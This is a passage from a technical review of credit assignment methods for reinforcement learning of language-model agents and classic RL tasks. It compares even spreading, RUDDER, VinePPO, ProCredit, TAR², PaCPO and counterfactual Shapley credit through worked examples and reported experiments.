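Zhou and colleagues attribute the result to how many of the necessary calls each method reinforces. To exchange an item, the agent has to look up the customer, retrieve the order, find the replacement product and then write the exchange to the database. Successful episodes need a chain of 5 to 8 such calls. The lookups leave the database unchanged, so in 98% of episodes all the measurable progress falls on one turn, usually the final write. But in every successful episode, the write used identifiers that earlier lookups had returned. Progress-turn credit therefore reinforces only one call in the chain, while even spreading reinforces them all.

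RUDDER's theory suggests a more specific problem with crediting each turn only for its own progress. Immediate rewards are a reliable guide to a turn's value only when no further reward is expected. A lookup earns nothing immediately but makes a large later reward possible, so this scheme will undervalue it. Spreading credit evenly doesn't have this fault, and REINFORCE already does it when the only reward comes at the end, because the return from every turn onwards is the same.

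Zhou and colleagues tested a scheme that credits each turn with all the progress from that turn onwards. On a second benchmark, it scored 0.025 higher than spreading the same total credit evenly (confidence interval $-0.019$ to $+0.069$), and 0.045 higher than crediting only the turns whose effects the checker could see. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against ignoring later rewards and weaker evidence against trying to find the important steps.

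Random placement probably fails for a different reason. Every turn is equally likely to receive the credit, so the scheme amounts to even spreading with added noise. In a single update, that noise could do as much damage as neglecting the lookups. Over a long training run the noise should average out, whereas progress-turn credit would keep neglecting the lookups. Similar scores after one update therefore don't show that the two schemes would stay similar.

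### When targeting should pay

How much of the chain the checker can see determines whether targeting can work, according to Zhou and colleagues. They define the *verifier information density* as

$$V_d = \frac{k}{C},$$

where $C$ is the number of steps in the chain and $k$ the number whose correctness the checker reveals separately. For the retail tasks, $V_d$ is about 0.15.

They varied this fraction, $V_d$, in an artificial task with 12 turns. Some turns had one correct action, which counted only if the agent had also got all the earlier ones right. As $V_d$ rose from 0 to 1, the advantage of targeted credit over even spreading rose from $-0.43$ to $-0.36$, $-0.27$, $-0.11$ and finally $+0.36$. Targeting became better at a $V_d$ of about 0.81, and this threshold ranged from 0.75 to 0.91 for chains of 4 to 10 steps.

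Common benchmarks for tool-using agents are well below this threshold. A checker that examines only the state of the world can't score a lookup without information about which lookups were needed. Even BFCL V3, a tool-use benchmark that checks the state after every turn, reaches only about 0.4.

The only evidence for the threshold comes from the artificial task. When Zhou and colleagues raised $V_d$ for a real model by giving it the correct labels for lookups, concentrated credit still did no better than even spreading. That result favours even spreading in practice, but the theory's prediction that concentrated credit eventually does better remains unconfirmed for language models.

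### Replications

The pattern held on BFCL V3 with Qwen3-8B. Over eight seeds, crediting only the visible steps scored 0.036 below even spreading, and placing credit at random scored 0.034 below it. With ToolACE-2-8B, a tool-use model from the Llama family, crediting only the visible steps scored 0.048 below even spreading over 32 seeds, with a confidence interval from 0.033 to 0.063. Models too weak to complete the chain, such as the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, showed no detectable effect.

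In these comparisons, spreading credit evenly also assigns more credit in total, because every turn gets the full advantage. Zhou and colleagues limited the size of each update to reduce the effect of this difference, then ran a test on ToolACE that held total credit fixed. The table shows success rates relative to spreading the same total over all turns.

| Where the credit goes | Difference in success rate |
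|---|---|
| One turn | $-0.048$ |
| About three turns, visible to the checker | $-0.017$ |
| About three turns, chosen at random | $-0.003$ |
| Every tool call, five or six turns | $+0.010$ |

Only the single-turn scheme is clearly worse than even spreading. Visible-step credit is also slightly worse, but the difference is within the noise. Giving each turn the full advantage, as ordinary GRPO does, improves on even spreading by 0.033. About two-thirds of the gap between visible-step credit and ordinary GRPO on this test therefore comes from how much credit the turns receive rather than which turns receive it.

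*Coverage, Not Credit* (2026) reports a similar result for a different kind of training, which tries random changes to an agent's modules and keeps those that help. Trying more changes in the module where failures occurred was no more efficient than dividing them equally among the modules, and it did harm when it interrupted progress in another module.

The main limitation is that each comparison covers one policy update. Zhou and colleagues chose this because after the first update each copy would collect different episodes, and the comparison would no longer isolate the credit scheme. But people use credit assignment methods over hundreds of updates, during which small differences could grow or disappear.

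### Better step values in full training runs

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence against this view. To value each reasoning step, VinePPO has the model complete its answer from that point nine times, then averages the results. The advantage of a step is the change in this average. Everything else is the same as in PPO, including the settings, which the researchers had tuned for PPO.

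The experiments trained models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems. VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and another method that spreads credit evenly. On the harder set, it matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with the smaller model and two-thirds of the time with the larger one, although each update took longer. Accuracy also rose as the number of continuations increased from one to three to nine, so better credit assignment produced better results.

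VinePPO's credit is often highly concentrated. In one solution about a parabola, the two steps that complete the square had advantages of 0.2 and 0.5, and the other six had advantages of zero. Concentration is therefore not harmful in itself. VinePPO's estimates are correct on average and include the later effects of each step, unlike the progress-turn credit in the retail experiment.

The extra continuations take a lot of computation, however, and the reported time savings are relative to PPO, so they don't show whether GRPO would catch up if it used the same computation to generate more answers. The answers were also limited to 1,024 tokens, far shorter than those of recent reasoning models. Zhang points out that for agents, rereading the text doesn't restore an external environment, so the method needs a way to save and reload databases, files or web pages.

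Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, avoid this cost in AppWorld by running the task's own checks after every turn. If $\Phi_t$ is the fraction of checks that pass after turn $t$ and $R$ is the final pass-or-fail reward, the return from turn $t$ is

$$G_t = R + 0.5\,(\Phi_T - \Phi_{t-1}).$$

Suppose a task has three checks. The agent reads a list of alarms, fixes one, then another, and stops with the third still wrong. The reading turn and the first fix each have a return of 0.33, and the second fix has a return of 0.17. Unlike progress-turn credit, these returns give the reading turn credit for the fixes that followed it.

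Ma and colleagues compared ProCredit with GRPO, which spread the same episode scores evenly. Over full training runs, ProCredit's task completion rate was higher by 6.1 percentage points with a 4-billion-parameter model, 3.4 with a 9-billion model and 2.2 with a 35-billion model. The gains are evidence that timing matters beyond the first update, but the two smaller ones are about as large as the variation between runs. ProCredit's extra term also increases the difference between good and bad episodes, so some of the gain may not come from crediting the right turns.

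### T1 and the ordinary value function

*T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, September 2026) gives every token the same final score but subtracts a learned baseline that varies by token. The project trained a 122-billion-parameter model to work in a Linux terminal on tasks that can take 300 turns or more. The only reward comes at the end of a task and equals the number of tests the model's work passes, divided by 20. Training uses PPO with an ordinary value network. Under the project's settings, the advantage at each token is the final score minus the network's prediction at that point.

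This training raised the share of tasks solved on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 49.4% to 64.0%. The same team's GRPO run scored 51.7% at steps 10 and 20, the only two checkpoints they tested, while the PPO run reached 56.2% at step 10. But GRPO also uses its budget on repeated attempts at the same tasks and learns nothing from a group with identical scores, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of credit assignment.

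T1 shows that long agent tasks don't require a specialised credit model, but it doesn't show that the value network identifies the important steps. The network explained 71% to 86% of the variation in returns. Kazemnejad and colleagues measured 70% to 90% for their PPO value networks, but for most of training those networks were still close to chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. In smaller runs, Yang and colleagues found that better predictions from the value network didn't raise the agent's reward.

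### What would settle the matter

Whether spreading credit evenly is enough may also depend on how much noise unrelated rewards add. In Ramesh and colleagues' tests, R-HCA had an advantage over an actor-critic when strong noise was combined with a long delay. The retail tasks lack this noise because they give only a single final score, with nothing like the apples in Key-to-Door.

Theory doesn't settle the question either. Jia and colleagues proved a result about outcome labels that is a reason not to pay for step labels. It doesn't justify treating all steps alike, because their method still fits a separate reward to each step.

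A decisive experiment would train models for hundreds of updates with even credit, with learned credit, and with the same learned credit moved to random turns, keeping total credit equal. A fourth condition would combine even credit with the extra computation that the learned method uses. If learned credit beat random placement but not the fourth condition, its estimates would be informative but not worth the extra computation. The experiment would need many seeds and a large test set, because when Zhou and colleagues tested the same trained models twice, one score changed by 0.159, three times the effect they were trying to measure.

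## Does the objective stay the same when the learned model is wrong?

Most of these methods depend on a learned estimate of credit, and early in training that estimate is usually poor. Researchers often offer the reassurance that their method preserves the optimal policy, so a bad model can only slow learning down. This can mean any of three things:

- The objective is unchanged. Every policy has the same expected return under the new rewards as under the old ones, apart from a constant that is the same for all policies.
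- The updates are unbiased. Averaged over many episodes, they follow the true policy gradient.
- Training reaches the optimum. The agent ends up with the best policy.

Any conserving redistribution leaves the objective unchanged, however bad its model is. The redistributed rewards in every episode add up to the environment's return, so every policy keeps its expected return, which is all the proof of Theorem 1 requires. This holds even if the model is a network with random weights. But the updates can still be biased, and the final policy can still be poor.

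### Right totals, wrong updates

In the small Key-to-Door example without apples, a badly trained RUDDER network might predict a return of 1 after the agent takes the key and 2 after it leaves the key. Taking the key then earns 1, and the agent later gets 4 more for opening the door or loses 1 for walking away. Leaving the key earns 2, and the agent later loses 2. The total rewards for these three outcomes are still 5, 0 and 0.

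An agent that adds up all the rewards from each action onwards gets the right values, $1 + 0.8 \times 4 - 0.2 \times 1 = 4$ for taking the key and $2 - 2 = 0$ for leaving it. But Arjona-Medina and colleagues also propose policy-gradient updates that replace the Q-value with the redistributed reward for the current step alone. An agent trained this way would compare 1 with 2 and learn to leave the key. These updates are correct when the redistribution is optimal, but this one isn't. The paper's statement that "even non-optimal reward redistributions ensure correct learning" is therefore too strong unless the agent also counts later rewards.

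For an agent that does count them, there is a simple reason why the network's errors cause no bias. RUDDER's rewards from step $t$ onwards, including the final correction, add up to

$$\tilde{G}_0 - g_{t-1},$$

where $g_{t-1}$ is the network's prediction before the action. The prediction acts as a baseline. A good one reduces noise and a bad one adds noise, but neither changes the average update, because the network made the prediction before the agent chose the action.

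This protection disappears if the reward for a step depends on later steps. Suppose the agent waits for one step before choosing whether to take the key, and a model that takes the finished episode as input assigns the reward of 5 to the waiting step. The total is right, but no reward follows the choice, so the average update for taking the key is zero. Attention weights computed from a complete answer, as in Chan and colleagues' method, can cause the same kind of bias, because a later token can change how much reward earlier tokens receive. Using the whole episode's total for every action would avoid the bias, but then the redistribution would have no effect.

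Hindsight methods don't change the environment's reward, so a wrong model can affect their updates but not their objective. In the same example, the correct probability that the agent took the key, given that the door opened, is 1. A very bad classifier might estimate it as 0.3. The door's contribution to the Q-value would then be $2 \times 0.3/0.5 = 1.2$ for taking the key and $2 \times 0.7/0.5 = 2.8$ for leaving it, so the agent would learn to leave the key.

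### Right objective, poor policy

Even unbiased updates may not lead to an optimal policy. According to Arjona-Medina and colleagues, standard results on learning at two speeds can show that RUDDER's network and Q-values converge, but not that they converge to an optimal policy.

Potential-based shaping has the same limitation. Müller and Kudenko point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that how much shaping helps depends on the agent's initial Q-values and on the external rewards, although the optimal policy stays the same. They derive how shifting the potential can make shaping more effective. Adding a constant $c$ to the potential of every non-final state changes the bonus for each ordinary step by $-(1-\gamma)c$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $c = 10$, the bonus falls by 0.1 per step. If the Q-values start at zero, actions the agent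 has tried then tend to look worse than untried ones, which encourages exploration. With $c = -10$, tried actions tend to look better, and the agent may keep repeating whatever it tried first.

### When the rewards don't add up

Regression methods that train on a proxy reward without a final correction don't have RUDDER's guarantee, and they can go wrong even with unlimited data. For example, suppose an agent makes two choices, each 0 or 1, and makes the second without seeing the first. The proxy rewards each choice separately, so it can't represent the effect of a combination.

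| Choices | True return | Proxy total | Correction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 1 | 3 | 1.25 | $+1.75$ |
| 0, then 0 | 2 | 0.25 | $+1.75$ |
| 0, then 1 | 2 | 3.75 | $-1.75$ |
| 1, then 0 | $-4$ | $-2.25$ | $-1.75$ |

If all four pairs are equally common in the data, episodes that start with 1 return $-0.5$ on average and those that start with 0 return 2. Episodes that end with 1 return 2.5 on average and those that end with 0 return $-1$. The least-squares prediction for a pair is the average for its first value plus the average for its second, minus the overall average of 0.75. This gives $2 + 2.5 - 0.75 = 3.75$ for (0,1) and $-0.5 + 2.5 - 0.75 = 1.25$ for (1,1). The return of $-4$ lowers the prediction for every episode that starts with 1, even when the agent follows it with another 1. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore chooses (0,1) and gets 2, although (1,1) would return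 3.

More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the error comes from the form of the model. If the state recorded the first choice, the proxy could give the second choice a different reward in each case and fit all four returns exactly. The failure can therefore occur only when the return depends on something the current state leaves out. A final correction like RUDDER's would restore the true totals, as the last column shows, but only if the agent counts the correction when it evaluates both choices.

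### What refitting does

In practice an agent keeps collecting episodes and can refit the proxy to them. Suppose the agent now prefers (0,1) but still picks the other option 10% of the time at each choice. Starting with 1 now usually leads to (1,1), so its average return is $0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times (-4) = 2.3$, compared with 2 for starting with 0. Ending with 1 still has a higher average return than ending with 0, at 2.1 compared with 1.4. The refitted proxy therefore ranks (1,1) highest, which is the best pair.

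The recovery depends on how much the agent explores. If it picked the other option more than one time in seven, the $-4$ would still make starting with 1 look worse. If it never explored, every new episode would be (0,1) with a return of 2, so the data would contain nothing about the alternatives.

Refitting also helps for a more general reason. When the agent makes the two choices independently, a least-squares fit to enough fresh episodes gives the right difference in average return between the options at each choice. A small update based on that fit is therefore unbiased, even though the proxy as a whole has the wrong optimum. In contrast, RUDDER with a bad network and an agent that looks only at immediate rewards has the right objective but biased updates.

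The fit is only right for the policy that produced the data, so large policy changes between refits can undo the benefit. Suppose (0,1) returned 1 instead of 2, and the agent switched to the highest-scoring pair after every refit, used only its newest episodes, and explored 10% of the time. After the first fit, to evenly spread data, the agent would choose (0,1). The second fit would score 1 higher as the first choice and 0 higher as the second, because it evaluates each choice using data in which the other is mostly unchanged. The agent would then move to (1,0) and get $-4$. After the third fit it would return to (0,1), and it would keep alternating between these two pairs, never switching to (1,1). Changing the policy a little at a time would break this cycle.

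### Discounting

Redistributed rewards that add up to the original total can also change the objective if the agent discounts future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward of 5 that arrives in 20 steps is worth $5 \times 0.95^{20} \approx 1.79$ now, so an agent choosing between it and an immediate 3 should take the 3. If a redistribution moves the 5 to the moment of the choice, the agent will choose the 5 instead. Moving it to fewer than ten steps away is enough to change the choice, because its discounted value is then greater than 3.

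The redistribution can avoid this by shrinking the reward it moves, so that the agent receives 1.79 at the moment of the choice. In general, the redistributed rewards must have the same discounted sum as the original rewards in every episode.

Whether the reversal is a mistake depends on why the agent discounts. If a later reward is worth less, as with a payment that could have earned interest had it come sooner, the agent now has the wrong goal. If the designer added the discount only to make learning stable, 5 is better than 3, and moving the reward removes a distortion. Temporal Value Transport and synthetic returns rely on the second case, because they are meant to make an agent pursue rewards that its discount factor would otherwise make negligible.

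### Which reward changes are harmless

Like potential-based shaping, multiplying all rewards by a positive constant preserves the optimal policy, as *Policy invariance under reward transformations* notes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies every harmless reward change for each of several purposes. It assumes finitely many states and actions, a discount factor below 1, and a reward that depends only on the state, the action and the next state. Leaving aside transitions that can never happen, its results are as follows.

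| What has to stay the same | Reward changes that keep it the same |
|---|---|
| The return of every possible episode | Potential-based shaping with a potential of zero in every starting state |
| Preferences between all gambles over episodes | Potential-based shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and multiplication by a positive constant |
| The policy of an agent that favours better actions but keeps some randomness | Potential-based shaping, and changes that keep the average reward for each state and action |
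| The set of optimal policies | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal in every state |

For the last row, Skalse and colleagues give an exact test. A new reward $R_2$ passes if there is a function $\Psi$ of the state such that

$$\mathbb{E}[R_2(s,a,S') + \gamma\Psi(S')] \le \Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action was optimal under the original reward. Here $S'$ is the next state, and $\Psi$ is the best value the agent can reach under the new reward. The test covers far more than potential-based shaping, but it is hard to use in practice because one has to know the optimal actions first.

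Preserving only the best policy is also a weak requirement. Suppose an agent has three options that return 3, 2 and $-4$. Swapping the 2 and the $-4$ meets the requirement, because the option that returns 3 is still best. But an agent that never discovers that option would now choose the one that really returns $-4$. Since training often stops short of the optimum, it matters whether a method preserves the ranking of all policies or only the best one. Conserving redistributions preserve the whole ranking when there is no discounting.

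They also preserve the size of the gaps between policies, which matters when the training objective includes a bonus for randomness. The third row omits multiplying rewards by a constant because doubling every reward halves the bonus's relative weight, which makes the agent less random. Language-model training often includes a similar term that keeps the model close to its starting point, so a method that rescales rewards can change the result even if it preserves the original optimal policy.

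As the first row shows, a redistribution that keeps every return the same must be potential-based shaping if its reward depends only on the current transition. RUDDER is less constrained because its reward can also depend on the previous step.

The same result shows when regression on totals is safe. If the true reward has this simple form and the proxy reproduces the return of every possible episode, not just those in the data, the two can differ only by a potential, which doesn't change which policy is optimal. In the earlier example, the fitted rewards of 100 for the key and $-95$ for the door matched the returns perfectly until the agent did something new and walked away.

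### A guarantee for teams

TAR² (Temporal-Agent Reward Redistribution), which divides a team's reward among time steps and team members, is designed to give a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model's accuracy. Some earlier methods for teams train a network to predict individual rewards that should add up to the team's return, so the total is right only if the predictions are. In TAR², the network produces scores, and a separate step turns them into shares that add up to exactly 1, so the individual rewards always add up to the team's return.

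The normalisation works as claimed, but the proof that it preserves the optimal policy has a gap. The proof defines a player's potential as the team's final return multiplied by the share the player has received so far, and applies the theorem on potential-based shaping. That theorem requires a potential that depends only on the state, but this one depends on how the episode ends. It also ends at the player's entire share of the return instead of at zero. The share therefore becomes part of the player's objective, and the player can influence that share.

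In the version the proof covers, each player receives the team's reward plus a personal share of it. Suppose one plan earns a two-player team 10 points, and the network assigns the first player 20% of the credit. Another plan earns 8 points, and the network assigns that player 80%. The first player prefers the worse plan, because it receives $8 + 6.4 = 14.4$ from that plan and only $10 + 2 = 12$ from the better one. The two players' rewards still add up to more under the better plan (30 versus 24), but each player learns from its own reward.

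In a second argument, based on the gradient, TAR² writes an agent's objective as the team's return multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 that varies from episode to episode, and then treats this factor as a constant. That step is valid only if the agent can't affect the factor. With a single agent this isn't a problem, because the agent's share is always the whole return and the reward doubles.

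TAR² still outperformed its competitors on three football tasks and three combat tasks, and learning became unstable without the normalisation. This is evidence for keeping totals exact, even though the theoretical guarantee doesn't hold for every player. The same experiments included a method that divides the team's reward equally among all steps and players. This method also keeps the total exact and has no learned credit model that could be wrong, but its performance levelled off early.

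### Telescoping rewards in conversation

*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a potential that does return to zero. An agent and a partner, each with private information, talk to agree on a plan, such as who should present to a client. Both then record the plan. The reward is 0.8 if the records match and the plan works for both sides, plus 0.2 if a language model judges that the conversation supports the plan.

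Every scenario comes in two versions that differ in one private fact and have no correct plan in common. In one, Maya can attend the meeting and should present. In the other she can't, so her colleague Leo should. After each turn, the method, PaCPO, asks the agent for the plan it would record at that point and checks it against both versions. The potential is 0.25 if the plan fits the agent's own version. It rises by another 0.10 if the partner has revealed the private fact and the plan from the other version wouldn't work here. (It falls by 0.10 if only the other version's plan works.) Each turn earns the change in potential:

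$$r'_t = r_t + \Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}, \qquad \Phi_0 = \Phi_T = 0.$$

Suppose Maya can't attend, but Leo at first plans for her to present. The potential is 0. Leo then asks Maya, she answers, and he changes the plan. This raises the potential to 0.35, so that turn earns 0.35. If the final plan passes both checks, the last turn earns the remaining 0.65, for a total of 1. If it fails both, the last turn earns $-0.35$, for a total of 0.

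This potential isn't a function of the state either, because it depends on a plan sampled from the agent, a second conversation, and a language model's judgement about whether the partner has revealed the fact. Any of these can be wrong, but if a mistake adds 0.10 to the reward at one turn, later rewards subtract it by the end of the conversation. Because Kang and colleagues use no discounting, every conversation keeps its original total reward. The rewards from any turn onwards add up to the final reward minus the potential before that turn, so the potential acts as a baseline, as RUDDER's predictions do.

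An 8-billion-parameter model passed both checks in 20.4% of conversations before training, 25.0% after training with PPO, 26.3% with GRPO and 28.3% with PaCPO. PPO and PaCPO give every conversation the same total reward, so the difference between their results must come from how well the agent learns, not from a different objective. The evidence for that difference is thin, because PaCPO passed only eight more of the 240 test tasks than PPO and five more than GRPO. Shuffling the credit among the turns gave 26.3%, also only five tasks fewer than PaCPO.

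### What each method preserves

The table compares the guarantees. "Totals" means every episode keeps its original return, which leaves the objective unchanged for an agent that doesn't discount future rewards. "Updates" means the average update is correct.

| Method | What it preserves | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | Ranking of all policies | Potential depends only on the state and ends at zero; agent and bonus use the same discount factor |
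| RUDDER and Align-RUDDER | Totals | Final correction included |
| RED | Totals, minus a constant for each prompt | None beyond no discounting |
| Chan and colleagues' attention weights | Totals | Weights add up to 1 |
| RREDCoT | Totals | Weights add up to 1, which its main experiment didn't ensure |
| PaCPO | Totals | Potential is zero at the start and the end |
| TAR² | The team's total, but not each player's objective | Shares add up to 1 |
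| Least-squares return decomposition | Expected returns, approximately | True reward is a sum of per-step rewards that the model can represent, and the data cover what the new policy does |
| Hindsight credit assignment (state version) and R-HCA | Objective always; updates conditionally | Exact hindsight probabilities |
| COCOA | Objective always; updates conditionally | Exact probabilities, and a description that contains everything needed to predict the reward |
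| Mesnard and colleagues' baseline | Objective always; updates conditionally | Future information is independent of the action, given the state |
| VinePPO | Objective and updates | Agent can restart from any step |
| ProCredit | A policy that always succeeds stays optimal | Success means passing every check |
| AttnSR | Every success outscores every failure | Pass-or-fail reward |
| Temporal Value Transport, synthetic returns and guidance rewards | No general guarantee | |

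## Does the credit go to the steps that caused the reward?

A model can predict every return correctly and still credit the wrong step, for example through explaining away. It can even credit a step that had no effect on the reward, because an event can reliably accompany a reward without causing it.

### The key and the painting

Suppose the first room of the small Key-to-Door example has two routes through it. A painting hangs beside one of them, and the agent can reach the key from both. There are no apples, and an agent with the key always opens the door. So far, the agent has either walked past the painting and taken the key, for a return of 5, or used the other route and left the key, for a return of 0. A model that divides the return between the painting and the key has to satisfy only

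$$r_{\text{painting}} + r_{\text{key}} = 5.$$

Giving all 5 to the key fits the data, and so does giving all 5 to the painting. The smoothing penalty in randomized return decomposition would favour 2.5 each, whether or not the painting helps open the door. An uneven split between the key and the door would be less serious, since the agent needs both of them but doesn't need the painting.

If the painting gets all 5 points, the agent learns to walk past it. The agent's true return rises at first, because it still takes the key whenever it goes that way. But nothing rewards taking the key, so random changes in the policy can make the agent stop taking it. If picking up the key carried a 1-point penalty, the agent would learn to leave the key whenever the painting's share was above 4.

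The error becomes visible the first time the agent passes the painting without picking up the key. The return is 0, so the painting must be worth 0 and the key 5. More episodes of the original two kinds would never reveal the error, but a designer can produce the evidence deliberately by preventing the agent from picking up the key or by removing the painting.

Synthetic returns have the same gap, as Raposo and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest fitting the states in order, so that each one predicts only what the earlier ones left unexplained. That would give a unique answer, but the wrong one here, because the agent passes the painting before it reaches the key, and the painting would get the credit that should go to the key.

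Varied behaviour is a better remedy. In Raposo and colleagues' Chain task, an agent can reach the important state only by passing through the six states before it. A random policy reaches it in 0.8% of episodes, so early training included many episodes in which the agent visited some of those six states and received no reward.

### Four sources of misattributed credit

The painting is an example of co-occurring events. Credit can also go to the wrong step because of a hidden common cause or luck, or because the agent has stopped varying an action.

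An event can predict the reward without causing it if both have a hidden common cause. Suppose that in half of the episodes, a caretaker whom the agent can't see switches on a lamp in the first room and later unlocks the door. A method that rewards the agent for reaching predictive states could then teach it to switch on the lamp itself. The agent's own actions are less vulnerable to this error than recorded human decisions, because the policy chooses them using only what the agent can see and its own random draws. If human players heard the caretaker arrive and left the key behind, their records would make the key look useless.

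*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) uses a task with two branches to separate luck from skill. On one branch, the agent's last action determines whether it gets a reward of 1 or 0. On the other, a coin toss alone determines the reward. After a lucky toss, the last action deserves no credit, but an agent that reinforces everything before a reward will reinforce it anyway. This error averages out over many episodes, unlike the error with the painting.

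An action that never varies causes a different problem. In COCOA, the method from Meulemans and colleagues, the contribution of taking the key to opening the door is $1/\pi - 1$, where $\pi$ is the probability that the agent takes the key. The contribution is 1 when the agent takes the key half the time, about 0.01 when it does so 99% of the time, and 0 when it always does. Zero is correct as a comparison with the agent's usual behaviour, but it doesn't mean that the key doesn't matter. An agent that always takes the key also collects no episodes that show what happens without it.

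Learned estimates can be out of date even before that point. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (Schubert, 2022) found that the state version of hindsight credit assignment adapted poorly as the policy changed, and that extra training on episodes from a different policy could make its estimates worse. Schubert also gave the method a causal graph so that it could ignore parts of the state that don't affect the outcome. This version always beat the original on tasks with irrelevant details added. A graph with no link from the painting to the door would also solve the painting problem, but whoever draws it has to know that the painting doesn't affect the door.

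### Counterfactual Shapley credit

Li, Lee and Bareinboim give an action credit if replacing it would have changed the outcome. After an episode with return $Y$, their method picks a set $Z$ of the agent's actions, redraws them from a *baseline policy* and replays the episode in a simulator. If the replay returns $Y^Z$, the loss from replacing those actions is

$$f(Z) = Y - Y^Z.$$

The replay reuses the recorded events, including lucky ones, wherever its state and action match the original. Elsewhere it draws new ones.

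Replacing one action at a time would miss some causes. If the agent picked up two keys and either would open the door, replacing one pickup would change nothing. The method therefore uses the Shapley value, which averages the effect of replacing an action over all the sets of other actions that the method might already have replaced:

$$\phi_t = \sum_{Z \not\ni t} \frac{|Z|!\,(T-|Z|-1)!}{T!}\,\big[f(Z \cup \{t\}) - f(Z)\big],$$

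where $T$ is the number of actions. With a baseline that never picks up keys, each of the two pickups gets 2.5.

The original key example has one key, no painting, and an agent that takes the key half the time and tries the door four times in five. Suppose the baseline is the agent's own policy, and consider an episode in which the agent takes the key and opens the door. Redrawing the key decision from that policy lowers the average return from 5 to 2.5, redrawing the door decision lowers it to 4, and redrawing both lowers it to 2. Replacing the key decision therefore lowers the return by 2.5 if the door decision is kept, and by 2 if the door decision has already been replaced. The key decision's credit is the average of the two, 2.25. The same calculation for every kind of episode gives the following credits.

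| What the agent does | Original return | Credit for the key decision | Credit for the door decision | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the key, opens the door | 5 | $+2.25$ | $+0.75$ | $+3$ |
| Takes the key, walks away | 0 | $+1$ | $-3$ | $-2$ |
| Leaves the key | 0 | $-2$ | 0 | $-2$ |

Taking the key earns $0.8 \times 2.25 + 0.2 \times 1 = 2$ on average, which is its true advantage. The total in each row is the original return minus 2, the baseline's average return.

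Li, Lee and Bareinboim claim that training on these credits preserves the optimal policy. The totals support this if the baseline is fixed, because a fixed baseline lowers every policy's total by the same constant. But in training they use the agent's current policy as the baseline, so the average total is zero for every policy. The credits can then guide the next update, but they can't be used to tell which of two policies is better.

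Their proof that the updates are unbiased also has a gap, because it multiplies each action's gradient by the total credit for the episode, while the update they state uses only that action's own credit. In the table, opening the door gets 3.75 more credit than walking away, but the true difference is 5. The missing 1.25 is in the key's credit, which depends on what the agent later does at the door. The agent still learns to open the door, but the update for that action is a quarter too small. Their training algorithm adds up credits from each action onwards, but this wouldn't recover the missing part, because the key's credit comes before the action at the door.

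The choice of baseline can even return credit to the step past the painting. Suppose the agent walks past the painting half the time, and always takes the key on that route but never on the other. Redrawing the key decision from this policy changes nothing, while redrawing the route loses the key half the time, so the step past the painting gets 2.5 and the key gets 0. These credits correctly describe the policy, in which the route determines whether the agent takes the key, but not how the door works. With a baseline that takes the key half the time on either route, each step gets 1.25.

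Li, Lee and Bareinboim found a similar dependence in DoorKey, a small grid where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. When credit was measured against random behaviour, all 13 steps of the best route got nearly equal credit, because a mistake at any of them could ruin the attempt. When it was measured against an agent that heads straight for the goal and ignores walls, the credit went to the key, the door and the moves in the first room, and the steps after the door got almost none.

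### What the method has to know

The method needs a simulator that can replay an episode from any step. It also assumes that the random events at different steps are independent, which excludes the hidden caretaker. An exact calculation for 100 actions would cover about $10^{30}$ sets of actions, so Li, Lee and Bareinboim sample some of them and use each replay to update the credit of every action. In most experiments they used one replay per episode.

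Even a perfect simulator can't answer some questions about luck, because several causal models can fit the same environment, as *Look Back* points out. Suppose each of two actions wins with probability 0.5. A single coin toss might decide the result for both actions, or each action might have its own coin. After a win, the other action would also have won in the first case, but would have won only half the time in the second. No experiment can tell these cases apart, because the agent can take only one action per episode.

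Li, Lee and Bareinboim's replay rule assumes separate coins. If the agent picks between the two actions at random, its choice gets a credit of $+0.25$ after a win and $-0.25$ after a loss. These credits average to zero, as they should for an action that makes no difference, but the credit in any single episode still depends on luck.

They tested their method on small tasks they had designed, so they knew what caused the reward. In one, only the first of 100 actions matters and every reward is very noisy. Their method succeeded in all 1,000 runs, REINFORCE in about 58% and PPO in about 5%. In a 100-step version of the skill-and-luck task, their method beat all its competitors when rewards were noisy, but several matched or beat it without noise.

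In a third task, every action in a chain has to be right and a tempting shortcut is always available. The method was the only one to work on chains longer than 10 steps, but only when combined with a replay system that favours episodes containing important actions. It needed fewer episodes than the other methods but not fewer simulated steps in total. These results are good evidence that causal credit helps when the simulator is exact and takes little compute to run. Li, Lee and Bareinboim leave tests on Atari and simulated robots to future work.

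### Asking a language model for the causes

A person would credit the key without any replays, because people know that keys open doors and paintings don't. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee, October 2026) uses a language model to supply this kind of knowledge. Its *explanatory world model* reads the record of an episode and lists the earlier events that plausibly contributed to each outcome, with a weight between 0 and 1 for each event. The language model was Claude Sonnet 4.5 in most experiments.

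A separate program then moves the reward to those events in proportion to their weights. It can repeat the process, passing reward from an event to that event's own causes. In one episode of Crafter, a survival game, the final reward was 4. The program first divided it among collecting wood, making a sword and collecting stone, then passed some of it back to placing a table and making a pickaxe. The shares add up to the original reward, so the redistribution is conserving. However, the language model's input includes the end of the episode, which can bias the updates. The same problem can arise with attention weights computed from a complete answer.

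Corcoll and colleagues moved all of Crafter's technology rewards to the end of the episode, and ordinary PPO then learned almost nothing. With episodes of up to 1,000 steps, their method scored about twice as much as LaRe, which uses a language model to design the inputs to a learned reward.

Corcoll and colleagues' most informative test of accuracy uses WordCraft, a game in which the agent combines items to make new ones. Because the recipes are known, they could also train an agent with credit based on the true recipes. On the harder version, which requires three combinations, the agent trained with the language model's explanations scored almost as well as the one trained with the true recipes, while PPO did little better than random play. The explanations were therefore good enough for learning, but similar scores don't show that they matched the recipes. Comparing the two directly would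 have been a stronger test.

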